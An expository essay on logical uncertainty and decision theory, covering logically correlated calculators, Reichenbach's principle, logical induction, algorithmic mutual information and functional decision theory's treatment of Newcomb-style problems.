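The product is a *latent* variable, meaning nobody observes it directly. The observer can learn it only from something that depends on it, such as one of the displays, her own pocket calculator, or a page of long multiplication. Once she knows it, seeing one display gives her no more information about the other, so the Markov condition holds again. The formula that explained the extra .16 in the trait example also explains the gap between .5 and .25 here. With the product in place of the trait, it gives .5 × .5 × 1 × 1 = .25.

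The resemblance is even closer if the machines can fail. Suppose that stray radiation makes each calculator show the wrong one of the two numbers 10% of the time, and that the failures are independent. The observer's credence that both will show 669186 is then .5 × .81 + .5 × .01 = .41, the same figure as for players who take one box after a one-box prediction.

Unreliable machines also show how evidence passes through the new variable. Suppose three calculators add the same column of figures, and two show 17 while the third shows 18. Most people would conclude that the answer is probably 17 and that the third machine made an error. Suppose also that we thought beforehand that 17 and 18 were equally likely, and that each machine is right 90% of the time and otherwise shows the other number. The readings then have probability .9 × .9 × .1 = .081 if the answer is 17 and .1 × .1 × .9 = .009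 if it is 18. So we should be 90% confident in 17, and 82% confident that a fourth calculator would show it. Each display is evidence about the answer and, through the answer, about the other displays. In the same way, one actor's illness was evidence about the food and therefore about the other actor. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, an earlier online post by Yudkowsky, makes this point with three calculators working out 123 × 456, two of which show 56,088 and one 56,086.

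This reasoning assumes that the machines fail independently. If the two that show 17 share a design fault, their agreement provides little more evidence than a single reading. We could then describe them as correctly computing some other function, and the output of that function, not the true total, would be the variable that links them.

Two machines running the same program also need the same inputs to match reliably. Yudkowsky distinguishes an *algorithm*, such as "multiply", from a *computation*, such as 678 × 987, which has all its inputs filled in and only one possible output. Machines running different computations can still be correlated. If the calculator on Neptune multiplies 678 by 988 instead, it will display a number exactly 678 higher than the Mongolian calculator does. We can put this into the diagram only if we already know how the two products are related. *Ingredients of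 Timeless Decision Theory* acknowledges that the method is incomplete here, because it lacks general rules for computations that depend on one another, or that reason about one another without a full simulation.

### Whether the product is a cause

Yudkowsky takes the diagram to describe an observer's uncertainty. He warns against reading the new arrows literally, to mean that an abstract number causes the displays to light up. The observer is uncertain partly about the physical state of the world and partly about the logical consequences of things she already believes. The second part, *logical uncertainty*, obeys the same rules of dependence and screening off as uncertainty about a hidden cause. In Yudkowsky's view, this justifies drawing it as a node, without any claim that calculations exist somewhere outside the machines.

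The product also fails the usual test for being a cause. *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, an Alignment Forum post by Hammond, Everitt, Richens and colleagues, defines causal influence by what interventions of Pearl's kind would change. We can change which numbers a calculator holds, but we can't change the product of 678 × 987 to see how the displays respond. So under this definition, the observer has a correlation that no common cause screens off.

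Hammond and colleagues also write that all statistical correlations are ultimately due to causal influences. In the comments on the post, a reader challenged this with the case of the same program running at opposite ends of the universe, which is much like Yudkowsky's. Defenders of the claim gave three answers, each partly right.

### What a statistician would say

They began by denying that there is any correlation to explain. A deterministic program produces its only possible output with probability 1. The product of 678 and 987 is 669186, so the probability that each calculator shows this number is 1, and so is the probability that both do. Since 1 × 1 = 1, the displays are independent.

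Adding random errors does not help either. If we ran the pair of 90% reliable calculators 1,000 times on this one multiplication, both would be right on about 810 runs, which is what independence predicts. The figure of .41 would not appear in these records, because it came from averaging over two possible answers, and the machines only ever have one. On this view, the diagram with the factory and without the product was correct. The inspected parts of each calculator completely fix its display, much as a list of preset answers would fix the readings in Mermin's experiment, and the observer has merely failed to work out what those parts will make it show.

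The challenger then suggested taking many samples from a single run in which both programs print the binary digits of pi. About half the digits are 1 and the programs always agree, so each program prints 1 with a frequency of .5, and both print 1 together with a frequency of .5 again. The reply was that successive digits are not independent draws from a fixed distribution, so their frequencies cannot show that the programs are correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about sea levels and bread prices.

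Comparing two copies of pi to sea levels and bread prices is not very good. A high sea this year makes a high sea next year likely, but as the challenger pointed out, learning the 100th binary digit of pi doesn't help anyone guess the 101st. Comparing changes instead of levels halved the coefficient for sea levels and bread prices, whereas two copies of pi would still match perfectly. The statistician could give a better answer by treating each digit as a separate variable, like each year's sea level. Because the 101st digit would be the same in every run of history, it cannot vary together with anything else.

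The last answer replaced pi with a random string. Suppose each program reads out stored bits that came from coin flips, and the two strings are identical. The outputs are now statistically correlated, but someone must have flipped the coins once and sent a copy of the results to each program, so the flips are a common cause. Separate coins are extremely unlikely to produce the same long string, and if they did, the match would be sampling noise.

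This is true of random strings, but not of the digits of pi. Two civilizations that had never been in contact could each write a program to compute pi, perhaps using different formulas. The programs' digits would agree for as long as they ran, so the match would not be sampling noise.

Medical statistics gives a more practical reason to take such matches seriously. Researchers often use a pseudo-random number generator, which is a deterministic program, to decide which patients receive a drug. Yudkowsky considers this good practice unless an earlier trial on the same patients used the same program with the same starting number, or seed. Suppose two researchers each assign the same 200 patients to drug or placebo, and both use the seed 1234. Every patient who got the first drug also gets the second, and no analysis of the second trial can tell the two drugs' effects apart. A statistician would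 be making a serious mistake to conclude that there was nothing to correlate because each assignment had probability 1 given the seed.

Some versions of Reichenbach's principle do not apply to these cases. In lecture slides on the principle, the philosopher Gábor Hofer-Szabó applies it only to correlated events with no direct causal "(or logical)" connection. The agreement between the two pi programs' outputs follows logically from what the programs are, so it is not a counterexample to that version.

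The two sides of the online discussion nearly agreed in the end. The challenger accepted that all correlations that are statistical in the defenders' narrow sense have causal explanations. A defender suggested that correlations between logically uncertain quantities might have a common logical "cause", and hoped that someone would one day state a logical version of Reichenbach's principle.

### Betting on an unworked sum

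The statistician could still object that it makes no sense to assign a probability of .5 to a product being 669186, because it either is or isn't. Yudkowsky answers that the same is true of a die already rolled and hidden in an envelope. The number is fixed, but most people would still say there is a 1 in 6 chance that it's a four. This kind of probability measures a person's uncertainty, and she can be uncertain about a product as well as a die roll.

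A stronger argument comes from choice. Suppose someone must choose between being shot if the product is 669186 and being shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. If she can't do the multiplication in time, she should choose the first gamble, since the other would kill her 15 times out of 16. To make such choices consistently, she has to treat the product as having a probability of about .5. (As it happens, the first gamble would also kill her, but she had no way of knowing that.)

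Bets also show what goes wrong if she treats the displays as independent. Consider two tickets, both adapted from Yudkowsky's examples:

| Ticket | Value if the displays are independent | Actual payout |
|---|---|---|
| $100 if Mongolia shows 669186 **and** Neptune shows 669168 | $25 | never pays |
| $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669186 **or** Neptune shows 669168 | about $1.58 | always pays |

Anyone who used the independent values would pay $20 for a worthless ticket and refuse to pay $2 for a guaranteed $2.10. The observer avoids both mistakes without needing any frequencies.

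This is a form of the *Dutch book* argument, according to which a person's credences are irrational if a bookmaker can offer her a set of bets that she is bound to lose. But by this standard the observer is irrational too, because the bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that she doesn't. If he has done the multiplication, he can sell her a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if the product is 669168, and she is bound to lose on it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) report in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that Eells noticed this problem in 1990.

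Ordinary probability theory is just as strict. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. The result of any multiplication follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and it must be at least as probable as "1 + 1 = 2". The observer's credence that the product is 669186 should therefore be 1. Only a *logically omniscient* reasoner, who knows every consequence of what she believes, could always meet this standard. So Yudkowsky's argument needs a weaker standard that permits the observer's credence of .5 for each display but rules out .25 for both together.

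### Logical induction

*Logical induction* is an attempt to provide such a standard. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Logical Induction*, and it treats a reasoner's credences as prices in a market:

1. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A credence of .5 means that the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 50 cents.
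2. Every day, a slow process of deduction proves some more sentences, and the reasoner sets new prices.
3. Traders buy and sell at those prices. A trader is any strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably fast, in what computer scientists call polynomial time.
4. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader can make unlimited profits from her while risking only a limited amount.

The bookmaker who has multiplied 678 by 987 can still win 50 cents. But a single win doesn't make the prices irrational, because the criterion rules out only prices that a fast method would keep winning against forever. The reasoner can therefore be ignorant of individual facts, but she has to take account of patterns she could have noticed.

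Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the criterion. Very roughly, for any trader there are prices at which that trader would not trade. The program merges more and more traders into one large trader, and each day it looks for prices at which this large trader would not trade.

Their theorems also cover pairs of machines. Suppose two programs calculate digits of pi by different formulas, and on day n we ask both for the same digit, which is so far along that neither could reach it for a very long time. Let Aₙ be the sentence that the first program's digit is even, and Bₙ the sentence that the second program's digit is even. Suppose also that no fast method predicts these digits better than chance, and that for each n we could eventually prove, by running both programs, that they agree.

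- The price of Aₙ approaches 50 cents as n grows, and so does the price of Bₙ. One of the theorems is that when a sequence looks random to every fast method, a logical inductor falls back on the frequency with which such sentences are true. For the same reason, it learns to give about 10% to the claim that a very late decimal digit of pi is a 7.
- The price of "Aₙ and Bₙ" also approaches 50 cents. If it stayed at 25 cents, a trader could buy a share in "Aₙ and Bₙ" for 25 cents, sell a share in Aₙ for 50, and wait for the proof. Since the programs agree, both shares end up being worth the same, and the trader keeps 25 cents. By keeping only a few such trades open at once, the trader could repeat this for ever at limited risk.

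The credences are therefore close to .5, .5 and .5, as for the two calculators. A reasoner who treated the programs as independent would be exploitable even by this weaker standard. A reasoner who meets it learns that the programs agree long before she could check any particular digit, because the sentences stating that they agree are easy to write down, even though each takes a very long time to prove.

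Logical induction also helps to answer the complaint that a probability must correspond to some frequency. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a sequence of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a cluster are all true if a certain late digit of pi is even, and all false if it is odd. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give each sentence a probability of about .5. But if the cluster of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, and if the cluster of 10,000 is then false, the figure drops to 10% or less. As long as both kinds of cluster keep occurring, the frequency never converges, so .5 is the right credence even though it isn't a long-run frequency. The defenders had a point about independent samples, since 10,000 sentences that are either all true or all false carry no more information than one, but a reasoner can have a sensible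 credence without independent samples.

Logical induction's guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is, so they do not settle what the observer's credence about this one multiplication should be on Tuesday. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also write in their 2017 paper that it is unclear whether logical inductors have good beliefs about *counterpossibilities*, such as what would follow if 678 × 987 were 669168. This uncertainty matters for any decision theory in which an agent asks what would follow if her own program gave a different output. Logical induction is still a standard reference point. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents it as one answer to logical uncertainty and suggests applying it to sentences such as "the opponent cooperates".

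### Frequencies and beliefs

The word "correlation" has two meanings in this dispute, and one set of machines can illustrate both. Suppose an engineer builds 1,000 pairs of machines. For each pair, she picks a distant decimal place of pi at random and sets both machines to report whether the digit there is even. In about 500 pairs both machines will show "even", and in the other 500 or so both will show "odd". This is a correlation between frequencies, and its common cause is the engineer's pick. Once we fix the place, each display has a probability of 0 or 1, so the pick screens off one display from the other, as Reichenbach's principle requires.

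If an observer knows which place the engineer picked for one of these pairs but can't calculate the digit, her credence that each machine will show "even" is still .5, and so is her credence that both will. The pick screens off the displays from each other in the frequencies but not in her beliefs. The dependence that remains is a *logical correlation*, a dependence in a reasoner's beliefs between events that reflect the same or related computations.

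Leaving quantum physics aside, Hammond and colleagues' claim is reasonable if it concerns frequencies across repeated trials. Reichenbach had frequencies in mind too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he used his principle to describe a statistical difference between past and future, by analogy with the second law of thermodynamics, and that difference doesn't depend on what anyone knows about arithmetic. But Hammond and colleagues' claim is false if it concerns what a person may reasonably believe. The observer is right to expect the displays to match, and she would lose money if she didn't. EDT's formula uses an agent's credences, so an evidential decision theorist cannot dismiss the match because it isn't a statistical correlation.

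For a logically omniscient reasoner, the correlation would not exist. She would see from the inspection alone that both calculators will show 669186, so her credences would be 1, 1 and 1, as the statistician calculated. Yudkowsky accepts this, and describes probabilities for computations as a way of coping with our lack of omniscience. A logical inductor loses the correlation gradually. Its credence in each sentence that deduction can decide eventually settles on 0 or 1. The two programs' answers to that question are then no longer correlated under its credences, though their answers to later questions still are.

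A correlation can be real even if it disappears when someone thinks harder. Any correlation disappears for a person who already knows how both events turned out, including the one between the sums in the dice game. To learn how both events turned out, she needs new observations in the dice game, but with the calculators she only has to finish working out what she has already seen.

A player who is still deliberating cannot have finished in this sense, because working out what she will choose is the same as deciding. If she knows that her predictor has run the same deliberation, then until she decides, she can regard the prediction as correlated with her choice, even after inspecting every detail of the predictor and herself.

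## Measuring the structure that two individual objects share

Statisticians measure correlation across repeated trials, so they can't find any between two machines that can each print only one string. Yet people often infer a common origin from a single match. If two students hand in essays containing the same unusual paragraph, their teacher can suspect copying without seeing more pairs of essays. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) gives the example of two companies selling T-shirts with the same sophisticated pattern, where nobody would believe that the designers came up with it independently.

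*Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008) turns this kind of reasoning into a theory. The theory replaces probabilities with description lengths, so it applies to any individual object that we can write as a string of bits.

### Counting shared bits

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A typical record of a million coin flips has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints it is much shorter than one that lists every flip. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, stresses that this measure applies to an individual object without assuming a distribution it came from, and that any universal computer gives roughly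 the same value.

The *algorithmic mutual information* of two strings is the number of bits we save by describing them together instead of separately:

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

K(x, y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both x and y. Suppose someone flips a coin 300 times, then copies flips 1 to 200 into one notebook and flips 101 to 300 into another. Ignoring small overheads, each notebook takes 200 bits to describe, and the pair takes 300. They share 200 + 200 − 300 = 100 bits, one for each flip that appears in both. Someone who has the first notebook needs only 100 more bits to describe the second.

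For long records of independent trials, this measure agrees with the statistical one. If a player takes one box half the time, and the predictor is right with the same probability p whichever choice she makes, each game contributes on average

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

shared bits. In the trait example p was .82, which gives .32 bits per game, or about 3,200 bits in a record of 10,000 games. The personality tester, with p = .6, manages only .029 bits per game. The tester's 100 games therefore come to 2.9 bits, and 2 to the power 2.9 is about 7.5, the factor by which the same record multiplied the odds of a real link.

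More generally, each shared bit doubles the odds that two strings came from one source, as long as random programs are a fair model of how such strings arise. *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hamzi, Clausel and colleagues, 2026) cites Leonid Levin's theorem that a universal computer running a random program prints x with probability of about 2^−K(x). Two independent random programs would print x and y with probability 2^−(K(x) + K(y)), while a single program would print both with probability 2^−K(x, y). The second probability is larger by a factor of 2^I(x : y), which doubles with each shared bit.

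### From shared bits to a shared past

Janzing and Schölkopf's *causal principle* is that if two objects share significantly more than zero bits, they have a common past, meaning that either one influenced the other or something else influenced both. This is Reichenbach's principle with shared bits in place of statistical dependence.

The principle is the simplest case of the *algorithmic Markov condition*, which covers any number of strings in a causal graph. Given the shortest description of its direct causes, each string must share no further information with the strings it does not affect. Janzing and Schölkopf prove that this is equivalent to a rule for adding up complexities:

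K(x₁, …, xₙ) = K(x₁ | causes of x₁) + … + K(xₙ | causes of xₙ)

The equation holds up to a constant. K(x | z) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given the most compressed form of z. So the shortest way to describe all the objects is to describe how each one arose from its direct causes.

A graph with no connection between the two notebooks fails this test, because it implies that the pair takes 400 bits to describe when 300 are enough. A graph in which both notebooks come from the original record passes, because the record takes 300 bits and each notebook takes almost none once we have the record. A graph in which the owner of the second notebook copied 100 flips from the first also passes, because the first notebook takes 200 bits and the rest of the second takes 100. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) points out that the condition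 can only narrow the possibilities to a class of graphs.

Janzing and Schölkopf's argument for the algorithmic Markov condition closely follows Pearl and Verma's theorem. They assume that a short program computes each string from its direct causes and a background string of its own, and that the background strings share no information with one another. These assumptions imply the condition. The argument has the same weak point as the theorem, which is the assumption that the background strings are independent. Janzing and Schölkopf acknowledge in a footnote that it would be circular to justify this by the causal principle, so they treat the independence of mechanisms as "a first principle". Their theory makes the teacher's suspicion precise, but it does not prove that shared structure must have a cause.

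The independence of mechanisms matters for machines that run the same program. When the same complex rule produces two objects from their direct causes, Janzing and Schölkopf infer a further causal link that explains why the rules are alike. This gives them an answer to the statistician. Suppose each of two machines always prints the same million random-looking bits. The outputs are statistically independent but share a million bits, so Janzing and Schölkopf would conclude that the machines have a common source, such as an engineer who designed both. The causal link is between the designs, so it exists even if nothing varies from one run to the next.

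### Random bits and digits of pi

Two civilizations that had never been in contact would also produce matching strings if they both computed pi. Janzing and Schölkopf avoid inferring a causal link here by counting shared parts as evidence of a link only if they are not "too straightforward" to come up with.

In one thought experiment, two people are each asked to write down a string of 1,000 bits. Both write 110010010000111111…, and we naturally assume that they agreed on it beforehand. Once we notice that the string is pi in binary, we can easily believe that they chose it separately. The length of the match hasn't changed, so its significance must depend on the complexity of the shared part.

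If two strings are identical, a program that prints both need hardly be longer than a program that prints one, so the strings share about K(x) bits. The following table compares three pairs, with c standing for the length of a program that computes pi:

| Two strings of a million bits | Complexity of each | Complexity of the pair | Shared bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate records of coin flips | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 0 |
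| Two copies of one record of coin flips | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| The first million binary digits of pi, computed twice | c + 20 | c + 20 | c + 20 |

The 20 bits tell a program that computes pi where to stop, since the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. Marking where that number ends takes a few more bits. If we double the length of the strings, the copied coin flips share another million bits, while the digits of pi share only one more. According to *Algorithmic information theory* (2008), pi contains "but a few bits of information".

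This is true only of digits counted from the beginning. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) points out that the first 100 digits of pi are much easier to specify than digits 1,001 to 1,100, because a program for a later block also needs its position. Suppose an engineer picks a 30-digit number at random and sets two machines to print pi from that position onwards. Specifying the position takes about 100 bits, so the machines share about 100 bits more than if both had started at the beginning. Those extra bits specify the engineer's choice, which is the machines' common cause.

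The two medical researchers who both used the seed 1234 are a similar case. If we take their software for granted, their lists of patients share only the ten or so bits of the seed, and 1234 is a number many people would choose. If they had both used the same random 128-bit seed, we could be sure that one got it from the other or that both got it from the same source.

The proviso also explains why Venetian sea levels and British bread prices are such weak evidence of a link. Both series rise, and that shared pattern has a very short description. Hamzi and colleagues simulated pairs of curves and found that false correlations were far more common among smooth, simple curves than among rough, complex ones. They recommend strong scepticism about a high correlation between two simple series.

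### What a matching predictor must know

Janzing and Schölkopf do not discuss Newcomb's problem, so what follows is an application of their theory and not one of their results.

Suppose an agent plays 1,000 games and takes both boxes every time because she accepts the dominance argument. A predictor who writes "both" 1,000 times is never wrong. But "both, 1,000 times" completely describes either list, so the lists share only about ten bits plus a constant. The predictor may never have heard of the agent and may just have found the dominance argument convincing too. Two agents can agree on a simple argument without a causal link, just as two civilizations can agree about pi.

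Suppose instead that her choices depend on arbitrary habits, and that no rule much shorter than the list itself reproduces them. A forecaster who gets all 1,000 right shares 1,000 bits with her, and one who gets 90% right shares about 530. Either forecaster must hold information about her, and by the causal principle some causal route must account for it. The forecaster may have observed her or something that shaped her habits, or the forecasts may have influenced her choices.

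A small number of shared bits, however, does not rule out a causal link, since the predictor who wrote "both" 1,000 times may have spent years studying the agent first.

Most real players combine simple arguments with personal quirks, and they have much in common with everyone else. Janzing and Schölkopf discuss the same difficulty with genomes. Two strangers' genomes share a huge amount of information because both people are human. To find out whether the strangers are related, we should count only the information their genomes share *given* what is typical of humans. They conclude that the question of whether two objects are causally linked only makes sense relative to some background information. For a predictor, general human psychology would be part of that background. Only matches beyond it would indicate that the predictor knows something about this player in particular.

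A single choice between one box and two carries at most one bit of information, so we learn almost nothing from one correct prediction. We can learn more by comparing the predictor with the agent than by comparing the prediction with the choice. A predictor that contains a detailed copy of a particular person's brain shares a huge number of bits with her, even if it only ever predicts one decision. The twin prisoners also share structure in this way, and their shared origin is the causal link the theory would lead us to expect. But if an agent's whole decision procedure fits into a few lines, a predictor could arrive at the same procedure independently.

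### Constants, compressors and running time

The constant c in the table hardly matters for a million coin flips, but it can matter a great deal for short or simple strings. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and switching to another language can change it by a fixed number of bits. Suppose that a program for pi takes 500 bits. If every shared bit doubled the odds of a common source, two civilizations that both computed pi would almost certainly have been in contact. That conclusion is absurd, because anyone who studies circles has a reason to compute pi, which makes a civilization far more likely to compute it than a random program is. So the verdict that pi is "too straightforward" depends partly on what we take for granted as well as on the number of bits.

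Janzing and Schölkopf accept that their equations set no threshold for a fixed pair of real objects, and they leave that choice to the context. K also depends on the choice of machine, which Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf concede in *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law* (2015) could arguably spoil its use in physics. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026), which applies the theory to self-reproduction, explicitly counts two strings as independent if they share at most k bits, and tracks error terms that grow with the logarithm of the strings' length.

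Another limit is that no program can calculate K for every string. Any compression program gives an upper bound on K, and so does the *minimum description length* method, a practical variant that *Identifying Causal Direction via Dense Functional Classes* (2025) uses. But mutual information is a difference between complexities, and upper bounds on all three terms do not determine its size.

Statisticians can't prove that two variables are independent, but they can reject independence at a chosen significance level. Janzing and Schölkopf point out that with algorithmic information we cannot conclusively establish even dependence. If we find a short program that turns x into y, both strings may still be simple in a way we have missed, like the 1,000 bits of pi before anyone recognized them. We can also miss a real connection. A long message and its encrypted version share most of their information,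 but if the encryption is good, nobody without the key can detect this efficiently.

*Causal Markov condition for submodular information measures* (Steudel, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2010) therefore extends the theory to measures that we can compute. The main requirement is *submodularity*, which means that an object never adds more information to a large collection than to a smaller part of it. Any such measure has its own version of the Markov condition, but how well that version indicates causes depends on how the objects came about. For example, counting the different words in a text is suitable if writers only combine their own vocabulary with words from texts they have read. Lempel–Ziv compression, which detects repeated passages, is suitable if they paste together passages from earlier texts.

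Steudel and colleagues tested two compression measures on passages from *Anna Karenina*. They built sets of four texts that shared passages according to a known causal graph, then checked how often a standard algorithm recovered the right class of graphs. They used 100 sets for each graph and length of passage:

| | Lempel–Ziv measure | Grammar-based measure |
|---|---|---|
| First graph, short passages | 98% | 53% |
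| First graph, long passages | 100% | 56% |
| Second graph, short passages | 95% | 97% |
| Second graph, long passages | 100% | 99% |

The two measures did about equally well on the second graph, but the grammar-based measure was wrong almost half the time on the first. The better measure had an advantage in this test because the experimenters made the texts by joining passages together, which is the kind of process that its Lempel–Ziv compression detects.

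A Lempel–Ziv compressor would do badly with pi because it finds no useful repetition in the digits and treats them much like coin flips. Two independently computed copies would appear to share nearly all their information, and we would wrongly infer a causal link. Janzing (2019), in *Non-statistical notions of independence in causal discovery*, says that deciding whether shared information indicates a causal relation under a substitute measure takes domain knowledge. Compressors also need long series. Hamzi and colleagues found theirs unreliable for series of fewer than 100 values and recommend at least 500, five times the length of the personality tester's record.

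Finally, K measures only the length of a program, not its running time. In Yudkowsky's example of the two calculators, a very short program can compute a calculator's display once we know that it holds 678 and 987 and will multiply them. Given their direct causes, the two displays therefore share almost no information, and the algorithmic Markov condition holds without an extra variable for the product. But it holds only because K is defined as if every calculation had already been done, so the observer's logical uncertainty has no effect on K.

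Janzing and Schölkopf mention a version of complexity that allows only programs that finish within a fixed number of steps. With a tight enough limit, knowing the result of one long calculation could shorten the description of another machine's result, so this version could detect a logical correlation. It is also computable, but the mathematics is harder, and mutual information is no longer symmetric, so x can contain more information about y than y contains about x. Janzing and Schölkopf leave a causal theory based on it as a future challenge.

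## What a predictor must share with the agent in functional decision theory

Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should take a prediction into account if the prediction would have been different had her decision procedure produced a different output. Shared information can show that a predictor and an agent have something in common, but not whether the agent should choose differently because of it.

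The idea grew out of *timeless decision theory*, which Yudkowsky built on the calculator diagrams. Those diagrams have a variable for the product that both machines calculate, and timeless decision theory adds a similar variable for the output of the agent's deliberation. Arrows run from that variable to her act and to anything else that reflects the same computation, such as the act of a copy or the result of a simulation. To evaluate an option, she sets the variable to that option and follows the arrows.

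*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) describes a similar method in terms of programs. Suppose the agent is a program S that must choose an output for some input. If another program runs S on that input as a subroutine, the choice determines what that program gets back, an effect Dai calls a *computational consequence*. The choice also has *logical consequences* for programs that never run S but contain something related to it, such as a differently written program that always gives the same outputs, or one that agrees with S on only some inputs. So even in this early version, a predictor did not need an exact copy of the agent.

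### The formula and two examples

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, gave the approach its current name. Nate Soares works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. In the notation used for Pearl's interventions, their theory values an option a as follows:

EU(a) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | do(F = a)) × u(a & Sᵢ)

Here F is the output of the agent's decision function, given her beliefs and what she has observed. CDT's formula is the same except that it sets the physical act instead of F. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) sums up the difference as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action."

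In FDT's graph of Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from F to the act and another from F to the prediction, so setting F changes both. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the sums are:

- One box: .99 × $1,000,000 + .01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: .01 × $1,001,000 + .99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT gives the same figures here. CDT holds the prediction fixed when it evaluates each act, so it still values taking both boxes at $1,000 more than taking one.

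An agent who follows FDT takes only the closed box, even though knowing that she follows FDT lets her be 99% sure that the box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that to imagine taking both boxes, she has to imagine her decision function giving a different output, and in that case the predictor would probably have left the closed box empty. When she imagines her act changing, she imagines an accurate prediction of it changing too, but she doesn't believe that her choice sends a signal into the past. Since a function has only one output for a given input, at least one of the cases she compares is logically impossible, and Schwarz is among the critics who object to this.

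The twin prisoners' case is simpler. If the woman sets her function's output to silence, her copy stays silent too and she serves one year. If she sets it to confession, both confess and she serves five years, so FDT recommends silence.

A prisoner may be unsure whether the other prisoner runs the same function. Suppose he does with probability s and otherwise flips a coin. Silence then means an average of s + 5.5(1 − s) years in prison for her, and confession means 5s + 2.5(1 − s), so FDT recommends silence if s is above three in seven, or about 43%. At that threshold the prisoners choose alike five times in seven, which is also the rate above which EDT recommends silence. But the theories can disagree if the prisoners' choices match for another reason. If the prisoners reason differently and choose alike 80% of the time only because a shared upbringing inclines both towards the same act,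 EDT recommends silence and FDT recommends confessing.

### Correlations that FDT ignores

FDT also permits the woman who fears the smoking gene to smoke. The gene affects what she does, but nothing that computes her decision determines whether she has it. Yudkowsky and Soares show the difference between a gene and a predictor by imagining two binding commitments. A causal decision theorist would bind herself to take one box if she could do so before the prediction, because this would make the predictor more likely to fill the box. She would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, because she already has the gene or lacks it.

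They nevertheless recommend abandoning the smoking case, partly because it requires an agent who doesn't know her own desires. They prefer XOR blackmail, a problem from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). A homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor knows whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in only two situations: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will refuse. She receives the letter, which explains this.

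EDT recommends paying because, given that the letter has come, a homeowner who pays has no termites and loses $1,000, while one who refuses has them and loses $1,000,000. But if 100 homeowners, ten of them with termites, are all disposed to pay, the predictor writes to the 90 without termites and collects $90,000. If all are disposed to refuse, it writes to the ten with termites and collects nothing. Ten houses have termites either way. The letter is a common effect of the prediction and the termites, so considering only homeowners who receive it creates a correlation between paying and having no termites, much as the publicist created one by discarding the misses.

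CDT and FDT both recommend refusing. In FDT's graph, the homeowner's function influences whether she gets the letter, but not whether the house has termites. Even if a predictor models the agent perfectly, FDT treats the correlation as a reason to act only if the outcome she cares about depends on what the model computes, as the contents of the closed box do in Newcomb's problem.

### From an exact copy to a coincidence

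The three theories give the following advice in Newcomb's problem as the predictor's grasp of the agent gets weaker:

| Basis of the prediction | FDT | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy or simulation | One box | One box | Both |
| Imperfect model | One box, if the model is good enough | One box, if the predictions are good enough | Both |
| Personality test | Depends on what produced the answers | One box, unless she already knows what the test detected | Both |
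| Nationality | Both | Both if she knows her nationality, otherwise one box | Both |
| Coincidence | Both | Both, if she knows that it is a coincidence | Both |

CDT's advice never changes, because in none of these cases does taking one box cause the closed box to be full.

Like the calculators, a copy needs the same relevant input as well as the same function. The timing makes no difference to FDT, so a simulation that finished yesterday counts the same as a copy deliberating now.

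Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor to represent the agent's decision-making with a mental model or notes on scratch paper, as long as it uses them to work out what the agent will decide. It doesn't have to run anything that resembles the agent's brain. They call the resulting relation *subjunctive dependence*, in which two systems that compute the same function both depend on that function's output.

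Errors by the predictor weaken the dependence without removing it. Let m be the chance that the predictor correctly works out the output of the agent's function, and suppose that otherwise the prediction is independent of that output. Setting the output to one box instead of both then raises the chance that the opaque box is full by m. For FDT to recommend one-boxing, m only has to exceed .001 with the original stakes and .05 in the small problem, the same thresholds as for EDT.

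The case is less clear when a predictor reliably computes a slightly different function, perhaps because it has studied a simplified version of the agent. Soares and Levinstein think the output of a decent approximation should still vary with the agent's own, but they concede that there is no full theory of when two algorithms are similar enough. A high rate of past agreement isn't enough to show that they are, because an approximation may agree with the agent on a thousand easy questions and use a completely different rule for the one she now faces.

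The personality tester's prediction may or may not depend on the player's decision function. If the questionnaire asked what the player would do when faced with two boxes, and she answered by thinking it through as she does now, then her answer and her choice came from the same function. If the questions were about music and holidays, and people with certain tastes happen to take one box, the test works like the smoking gene. A real test would probably mix the two. The closed box was full for 60% of one-boxers and 40% of two-boxers, a difference of 20 points, and FDT recommends taking one box if more than 5 of those points come through the player's decision function. EDT counts all 20 points, except any part that the player can already explain from what she knows about herself.

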